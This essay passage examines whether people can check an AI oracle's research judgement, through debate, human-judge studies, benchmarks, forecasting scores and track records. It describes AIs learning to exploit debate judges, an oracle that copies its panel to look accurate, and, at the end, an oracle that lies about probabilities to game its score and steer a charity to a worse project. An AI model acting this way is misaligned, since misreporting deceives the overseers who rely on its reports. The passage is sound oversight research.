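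Christiano objected that the same reasoning implies that proposals written by people would also almost always be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only partly true. People don't pick proposals at random from everything that would look convincing. Wentworth again answered that people know how they arrived at their own proposals. Both replies imply that the chance that a promising proposal is good depends on where it came from.

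### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

In the same discussion, Leike said that people probably could not avoid accepting some bad alignment proposals. He was less worried about them rejecting good ones, because an AI could always write more.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. This judge is skilled, but may be unable to write a good proposal. An AI submits 1,000 proposals, of which 50 (5%) are good. The judge accepts 40 of the good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones, so only 40 of the 230 accepted proposals, about 17%, are good.

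Now suppose the AI learns to make its bad proposals more persuasive, and the judge accepts half of them. The judge then accepts 475 bad proposals along with the same 40 good ones, so only about 8% of the accepted proposals are good. If the judge instead had the original acceptance rates and received proposals from a source that was right half the time, 400 of the 500 accepted proposals would be good.

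| Good proposals per 1,000 | Share of bad ones accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 50 | 50% | 40 | 475 | 8% |
| 500 | 20% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted proposal is good = odds that any proposal is good × (share of good ones accepted / share of bad ones accepted).

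For the original judge, the last term is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With the weaker source, the odds that a proposal is good rise from 1:19 to 4:19 once the judge accepts it. With the better source, they rise from 1:1 to 4:1. To reach 4:1 with the weaker source, the judge would need a ratio 19 times as high, which means accepting only about 1% of bad proposals while still accepting 80% of good ones. The quality of the source therefore matters as much as the quality of the judge.

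A second judge with the same error rates would help. If the two judges erred independently, about 46% of the proposals that both accepted would be good, even with the weaker source. Experts often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

The judge's average also doesn't show which good proposals are accepted. Suppose 10 of the 50 good ones contradict a belief shared by every expert in the field. A judge who rejected those 10 and accepted the other 40 would still have accepted 80% of the good proposals. But the charity most needed an oracle for those 10. Leike's remedy of asking the AI for more proposals would not help, because the judge would also reject any new ones that contradicted the experts' shared beliefs.

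## The view that people can judge better with AI help or teaching

Some researchers accept that people make systematic mistakes when they judge research, but think people could make fewer. They study scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Most of these methods use other AI systems to help the judge during a decision. Another approach is to teach the judge beforehand. Either approach might lead the charity's panel to accept good proposals that contradict its beliefs.

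### How a debate works

The best-known method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two equally capable AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A debate about the charity's twenty proposals might go like this:

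1. The first AI recommends the enzyme project, and the second recommends a gene therapy.
2. The second AI disputes one claim in the first AI's case, that the enzyme helps to cause the disease. It argues that the enzyme is only a by-product.
3. The first AI replies that enzyme levels rise years before the first symptoms.
4. The second AI objects that the patient whose blood showed the earliest rise already had symptoms.
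5. The first AI points to the date on that blood sample and the date of the symptoms in the patient's medical record.
6. A panel member compares the two dates and decides the debate.

The panel member never had to weigh all twenty proposals. A complete case for the enzyme project would answer every possible objection. If each claim rested on three others, for eight levels, the bottom level would have 6,561 claims. A debate follows a single path down to one of them. The result is evidence about the rest of the case because the second AI had every reason to attack the weakest claim it could find.

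All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, developers could reward AIs for winning debates, and the AIs would learn that honesty wins. People could then ask a trained AI for an answer without holding a debate each time.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, which made the judge's task easier than it would be in a debate about research.

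### What an ideal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved what debate could achieve in theory if the human judge were replaced with a polynomial-time program (one that is "quick" in the sense used for NP). If a single AI gives this program a certificate, it can settle questions in NP. If two AIs debate in front of it and both play perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

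For the school with 60 exams and ten time slots, a debate is enough to settle exactly how many timetables work, but a certificate may not be. The first AI states a total, then says how many of the working timetables put the first exam in each of the ten slots. The judge checks that the ten numbers add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the ten numbers must be false too, and the second AI points to it. The first AI then divides the timetables counted in that number by the slot of the second exam, and the debate continues in the same way. After 60 rounds, the judge has added up 600 numbers and only one timetable is left, which the judge checks to see whether it works.

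In symbols, let H be the judge's program and q the question. The first AI can win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = yes.

This means there is an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₂), there is an answer x₃, and so on until the judge says yes. A certificate uses only the first step, "there is an x₁". Each further round lets the judge settle harder questions, and if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, the limit is PSPACE.

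The theorem makes strong assumptions. In the timetable debate, the second AI must identify which of the ten numbers is false, and the computation might take longer than the age of the universe. The judge must always answer the last small question correctly. The original question also needs a precise definition, which "Which proposal is best?" lacks. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

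*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the first assumption. In its version of debate, an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But the AIs have to write out a complete argument that people could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works.

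### Flaws that nobody can locate

An AI may know that its opponent's argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in their experiments with debate and called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

For example, an AI that falsely claims 8,633 is prime could divide the possible factors up to 92 into ten ranges and say that none contains a factor. Its opponent would find the factor 89 and point to the range that contains it. If the number had hundreds of digits, the opponent could not do this. Both AIs could quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The opponent would have to guess which range to dispute. With ten ranges in each round, it would guess correctly five times in a row in 1 of 100,000 debates.

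An AI could defend a bad research project in the same way, with 500 plausible claims, one of which is false. Its opponent might have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar projects have failed, but not know which claim to dispute. If the panel rejected every argument that an opponent doubts but cannot fault, it would also reject correct arguments whenever an opponent doubted them.

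*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that claim down further. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the size of the error. At the last level, a person judges the claim.

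If one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, so its reward will be small. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that even it cannot find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win no matter what the estimator does. They also proved that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low without vastly more computing than the prover. The second guarantee holds only if the prover breaks each claim into a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

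A suitable argument is one that small errors do not overturn. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

If eight of twelve studies found that a drug works, overturning two of those eight would remove the majority. Overturning two at random would give each of the eight a 1/4 chance of being wrong and would always remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a mathematical proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could guarantee a mistake in the proof.

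The judge cannot tell good unstable arguments from bad ones, so this kind of debate rejects both. That is cautious, but the charity could miss some good advice. The case that the enzyme matters might rest on many studies and hold despite a few errors. An ambitious project that succeeds only if ten separate things are true would be much harder to defend, even if the oracle knew that all ten were.

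An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Even the corrected theorem covers only average results over many debates, and a person still has to judge the last claim correctly.

### Experiments with human judges

People do not always judge better when they have help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also had a list of questions that the model had written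 to guide their research.

Participants with the list got 73% of the answers right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting its every answer. Research made them more confident in the model's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. A common explanation was that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

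People who research an answer and find nothing against it should become somewhat more confident in it. If research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones, an answer that passes has an 83% chance of being right, up from 75%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall, in this example from 75% to 50%, because research would expose some of them. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to anything that supported the model. The charity's experts know more about their subject than these freelancers did, so they might search better, but they would also be reluctant to doubt an oracle that is usually right.

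Debate has had better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few non-specialists know about. Each participant chose between two statements, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

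*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics.

| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
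| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved people's answers in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. Rahman and colleagues also found that when a persuasive adviser argued for a false answer, only 49% of people who had started with the right answer kept it.

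However, individual judges in the newer experiment ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. A good adviser would usually choose the right answer, and trusting it might work better than holding a debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind helped human judges more than a leading model that chose its own answer did.

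Carro and colleagues found that people's judgements after a debate were more accurate when they were confident. Overall, 61% of judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Graham doubted that confident judges are any better, but among these non-experts they were. A panel could therefore give more weight to its confident members. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

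Companies that trained AI through debate could not pay people to judge every debate, so weaker AI models would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help such models judge. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85% to 79%, a fall that may have been due to chance. They also cite work in which AIs trained on debates learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as Wentworth would expect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges have weaknesses too, since the style of an argument can sway them even when the evidence stays the same.

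It may be better to show people evidence than arguments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the facts in sentences written by AI. Overall, an AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time and individual people were right 75% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The team therefore looked for ways to help people with those sentences.

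Individual accuracy on them rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when people saw search results and quotations from sources. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right but repeated its error if it was wrong. A short debate made no clear difference. The most accurate combination, which was right 91.3% of the time, used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a vote among people who had seen the evidence. On this evidence, the charity should ask its oracle for the blood measurements before it asks for the ranking.

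That combination worked because people were better than the AI on some sentences and the AI's confidence showed which ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable model on a wider range of questions. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify these questions. Combining the AI's answers with people's raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. If an AI had better taste than everyone, there might be even fewer cases where it was wrong and people were right.

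Help can also make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a new interface to check the work of AI agents. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

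Earlier experiments explain some of this disagreement. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debates did help with questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that, unlike the earlier debates, the later ones lasted until the judge chose to stop, let the judge question the debaters, and allowed only the debaters to read the story. Debate may therefore help most when the debaters can quote facts that the judge lacks. But an oracle's advantage in taste might come from weighing the same facts better, which it cannot prove with a quotation.

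Also in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On general knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. This fits a strategy of answering from your own knowledge when you can and otherwise trusting the chatbot. The strategy works while the person and the chatbot can each answer questions the other can't, but it gives people no way to catch the mistakes of an AI that is more knowledgeable than they are on every subject.

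Most of these experiments measured only whether judges reached the right verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have rarely checked whether judges who reject a bad answer have found what is wrong with it. A judge who rejects bad proposals for mistaken reasons may fail when the proposals change. There is also little experience with these methods outside the laboratory. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

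### When the last small question is a matter of taste

The charity's debate ended with two dates, but many debates about research would not end so neatly. The second AI might accept that enzyme levels rise early but still argue that the gene therapy would teach researchers more if it failed. The first might reply that a probable small success is worth more than an informative failure. The panel's question would then be narrower but still a matter of taste, and a panel that lacks the taste to answer the original question may also lack the taste to answer this one.

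Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry. Some judgements require people to combine many lines of evidence, but a debate examines only one. Others depend on ways of reasoning that the judge has never learned. For example, someone who knew nothing about probability could not follow an argument that relied on it until a debater had convinced them that probability makes sense. An advanced AI might rely on methods just as unfamiliar to today's experts.

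Supporters can reply that the smaller questions may still be easier. A reviewer who cannot rank twenty proposals may be able to say which of two experiments would be more informative if it failed, because most researchers have seen experiments fail. A debate also requires the reviewer to answer only one of these questions. If a full ranking depends on 20 of them, a reviewer who answers each correctly 90% of the time will get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. In a debate between perfect debaters, the same reviewer would be right 90% of the time.

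That calculation assumes that the last question is typical. A debater with a bad case would try to steer the debate towards the 10% of questions that the reviewer gets wrong. In 1870, a debate about the aether might have come down to whether a wave can travel through empty space. The question was small and clear, but physicists would probably have wrongly answered no, because every wave they understood travelled through some material. An honest debater could have proposed an experiment, but the judge would have had to wait for the result.

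Xu and colleagues had an AI model divide each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which the model was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required looking up facts. It made no difference in three tests of whether people could detect deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. The exact gains are uncertain because the study used only 191 questions across eight datasets.

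The value of a research project, like deception, may be missed when people check each part separately. A panel could approve a proposal's methods, sample size and budget one by one and never notice that its central question isn't worth answering. Debate has an advantage over a fixed list of parts because an opponent can raise that objection. The panel would still have to recognise that the objection was good.

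### Teaching the judge

If people lack the taste to judge an AI's choices, the AI might be able to teach it to them. Practice alone can improve their judgement. The people in Jain and colleagues' study came from the same pool in each round, and their unaided accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in the last. By the last round, the evidence that had helped them earlier no longer did, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

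The best-known attempt to teach experts ideas that only an AI had learned comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games.

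Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the new positions than in the first set. So even some of the best players in the world could learn from examples, without any explanation in words. But with four participants and no untaught group for comparison, the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from practice.

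Chess is a favourable case because games have clear results. Strong programs beat people, so everyone already knew that AlphaZero was stronger than the grandmasters. The grandmasters could therefore treat its moves as correct and try to learn from them. Anyone who doubted a move could play the position out many times and count the wins. The charity, however, does not know whether its oracle has better taste than its panel, which is what it wanted to find out.

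Chess lessons are also quick. A grandmaster can study 30 positions in a day or two and see the best move in each. A researcher who gets feedback on three important choices a year would need ten years to learn from 30 of them. And a chess position contains everything a player needs to know, while the value of a research project may depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

Teaching is also risky when nobody knows whether the teacher is right. Reviewers who learn to see proposals as the oracle does will agree with it more often, whether its taste is good or bad. The charity could test for this with old projects whose results are known. The oracle would teach one group of reviewers using some of these projects, and then that group and an untaught group would rank the rest without seeing the results. If the taught group agreed more with the oracle but ranked the projects no better than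 the untaught group, it would have learned only the oracle's opinions.

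## The view that results can confirm a judgement nobody understands

The charity could test an oracle on old projects without understanding it, just by counting how often its choices turned out well. Some people think a good enough record would be enough to confirm its judgement. If an AI had better taste than every expert, people who followed its advice would get better results, even if the experts disagreed with every choice and could not follow the explanations.

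As with any track record, people still have to recognise a good result, and they have to see enough results to rule out luck.

### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world championships. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a familiar kind of move, but played unusually far from the edge of the board. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, as DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. According to a participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on a demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly.

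Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo rated itself the likely winner from the middle of the game, although the commentators could not tell who was ahead. AlphaGo won, and nobody disputed the result, even though the experts had doubted the move and could not follow the program's assessment of the position.

Move 37 was good, but it probably didn't win the game. Hassabis calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo made dozens of other moves in that game, though, and a win doesn't show which of them helped. The main developer of KataGo, a stronger and more recent program, wrote in the same discussion that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes after move 37, and that other moves were about as good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019),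 KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move.

Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, could say only that it might have been a mistake or a creative move. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win did not show which it was.

AlphaGo won its match against Lee 4–1, which is better evidence of its skill than any single move, but still modest. If the two had been equally good, AlphaGo would have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat human players 60–0. A player of equal skill would do that about once in a billion billion attempts.

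Long records like this show that the best programs judge positions better than people do, and people can then use the programs to evaluate a single move. This is how they assessed move 37. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain such a move in words, because it depends on an intuition about which positions are better in the long run.

A record can also hide weaknesses. The developer says programs are far better than people at weighing quiet positions, but that professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs when one exact sequence of moves matters. A count of wins and losses would not show this. Unless the charity kept separate records for laboratory studies and clinical trials, it would have a similar problem if its oracle was excellent at judging the first and poor at judging the second.

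### How TasteVal scores experiments

Because few research decisions end in a win or a loss, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every problem in TasteVal a program that scores the solutions. They treat experimental taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half the compute counts as having twice the taste.

They also wanted to separate taste from programming skill, so they divided the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either the AI model under test or a human expert, describes each experiment in general terms. The Coder, always the AI model Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Nobody tells the Coder whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Coder may not give advice or fill in important details that the Researcher left out, and AI monitors check the messages between the two.

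TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models cannot learn the solutions in training, but they published one task that they had not used. In that task, the Researcher receives about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. A program scores how well that model predicts good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, but the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how much poor text to remove, and which experiments would help with those decisions.

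Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU), within a total of 120 hours. The Researcher sees how its solutions score on one set of data. Its final result is its score on a second set, which it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their subject and then worked under the same limits as the models, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Each model normally made six attempts at each task.

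The result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU hours the model needed to reach it.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker one's final score. The weaker attempt counts as taking all 40 hours. If the model needed 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert needed 10 hours to reach the model's final score, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

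Jaffe and Sherburn use a geometric mean to combine multipliers across attempts and tasks. A model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets 1 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give more than 2.

This method can't show how far a model has passed the experts. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2 whether it then improves a little or a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human terms.

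### What TasteVal found

Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but both intervals extended below 1, so those models may have been no better than the experts.

The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. A model that is ahead on average may be far behind on one kind of problem. The lead in final scores was also smaller than the lead in efficiency. Opus 5.5 improved on the score of a deliberately weak starting solution by 14% more than the best expert attempts did, but its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

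Nobody had to approve of a model's experiments. An expert might have thought it foolish to repeat the Zulu text twenty times, but if the trained model then predicted unseen Zulu better, the score improved. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks on which a model could do much better than the experts, so the experts' ability did not limit the scores. People still decided what counted as a good result when they wrote the tasks, and they checked suspected cases of cheating.

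People chose all the problems, though, so the score is not evidence that the models have strategic taste. The tasks were also deliberately easy to verify, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. Frontier research is slower and needs far more computing power, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their results may overstate how well the models would do at it.

The models also did not produce new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' official submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined known methods, "modified" ones changed the structure of a known method, and "invented" ones contained some part not found in the literature. None of the 540 were invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified,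 so none of theirs were invented either. TasteVal could have rewarded an idea that every expert would have dismissed, but there is no sign that any model produced one.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because the process is partly random. The best experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A score on fresh data will expose some of these mistakes, but a model can finish with a good solution and still be wrong about why it works.

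Finally, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a score existed but did not know how it was calculated and never saw one. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, so their multipliers might have fallen as much. Both models usually built their own tests of progress, but Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

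Even in those versions a program was keeping score out of the Researcher's sight. The charity has no such program for its twenty proposals.

### Scoring forecasts

When there is no program to score a project, people can ask an AI what will happen and compare its forecast with the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. They gave models a description of each experiment and earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict its score. A simple guess is that the score will be the same as last time, and chance variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the simple guess and that limit.

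The charity could ask its oracle how likely each project is to succeed, but it would need a scoring rule that does not reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score:

(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101 on one set of questions, while superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, averaged 0.081.

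Suppose the oracle believes that the enzyme project has a 70% chance of success. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it says 100%, its expected score is 0.30, and if it says 50%, 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and says p expects a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second part is the penalty for reporting anything other than q, and it is zero only if the forecaster answers honestly.

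Other rules that look reasonable fail this test. If the charity used the plain difference between p and x, the oracle's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty.

Even with a proper rule, a score means little on its own. A forecaster who predicts every day that the sun will rise has a perfect record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that forecasters should be compared with one another. The forecasting website Metaculus does this by matching ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots.

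The latest match was almost a draw. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring match, the bot team was the ten highest finishers out of 173, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, so luck probably helped some of them onto the team.

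ForecastBench, another comparison, is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone, although teams usually do better.

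Good Judgment also suspected copying. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. When GPT-4.5 was given those prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it.

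An oracle could build a good record in the same way, by working out what the charity's panel would say and repeating it.

### How many results it takes

Suppose the charity's experts, when asked which of two projects will do better, are right 60% of the time. The charity hopes that the oracle is right 70% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of resolved judgements it would need:

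N ≥ ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)² ≈ 181

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly finding a difference to 5% if the oracle is no better than the experts. The 0.84 gives the charity an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the oracle is right 70% of the time. So the charity needs about 180 judgements whose outcomes it knows.

The number depends heavily on how good the oracle is.

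| Oracle's true accuracy | Resolved judgements needed | Years to make them, at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 740 | 74 |
| 70% | about 180 | 18 |
| 80% | about 42 | 4 |
| 90% | about 16 | less than 2 |

This is encouraging for anyone relying on results, because an AI with far better taste than any human would stand out much sooner than one that was slightly better. But luck limits how far ahead its record could be. If the better of two projects turned out better only 75% of the time, even an oracle with perfect taste would be right only 75% of the time, and the charity would need about 78 results to notice.

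The formula also assumes that the charity knows its experts' accuracy exactly. The charity could avoid this assumption by having the panel and the oracle judge the same pairs and counting only their disagreements. In the earlier example, they disagreed on 30 of 100 pairs, and the oracle was right on 20 of them. By the same formula, the charity would need about 68 resolved disagreements to show that the oracle was right more than half the time when the two disagreed. At that rate of disagreement, it would need about 230 pairs.

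Forecasters on Metaculus can collect results quickly because their questions resolve within months. The enzyme project took eight years. If the charity made ten such judgements a year, it would make the 180th in year 18 and learn its outcome in year 26.

A large funder could start 180 projects at once and have its answer after eight years. But projects that rely on the same theory tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If projects come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, then N projects are worth about

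N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 18 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 180 projects are worth about 49.

Testing the oracle on old projects would be faster, since their outcomes are already known. But the oracle may have read about those outcomes in training, and then a high score would show only that it remembered them. The charity would need a model trained only on text written before the projects began. It would also need a good measure of success. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how quickly finished papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste. Citations also depend on what other researchers think of a paper, so a score based on them still partly measures human opinion.

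### Projects that nobody tried

Old records are also limited to projects that somebody chose to do. Suppose the charity keeps funding its panel's favourites and writes down what the oracle would have chosen. If the oracle opposes a funded project and the project fails, the oracle gets credit. If it supports a project that the panel rejects, nobody learns whether it was right. The record would show how well the oracle finds faults in the panel's favourites, but not whether it can spot good ideas that the panel dismisses. If the charity followed the oracle instead, it would not test the panel's favourites that the oracle rejects.

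TasteVal largely avoids the problem because many researchers can start the same task from the same point. Each model tries it six times and at least two people try it, so Jaffe and Sherburn can compare the results of different choices. A charity can't do this with a disease, because once one team has shown that the enzyme matters, no other team can start without knowing that.

Even under a proper scoring rule, the oracle can have a reason to lie if untried projects are never scored. Suppose it believes that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. The charity will fund whichever project the oracle rates higher, and only that project will be scored. If the oracle is honest, the charity funds A, and the oracle expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, where lower is better. If it says that A has only a 5% chance, the charity funds B, and the oracle expects 0.1 ×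 0.9, or 0.09. An oracle that cared only about its score would therefore steer the charity to the worse project and still have a good record.

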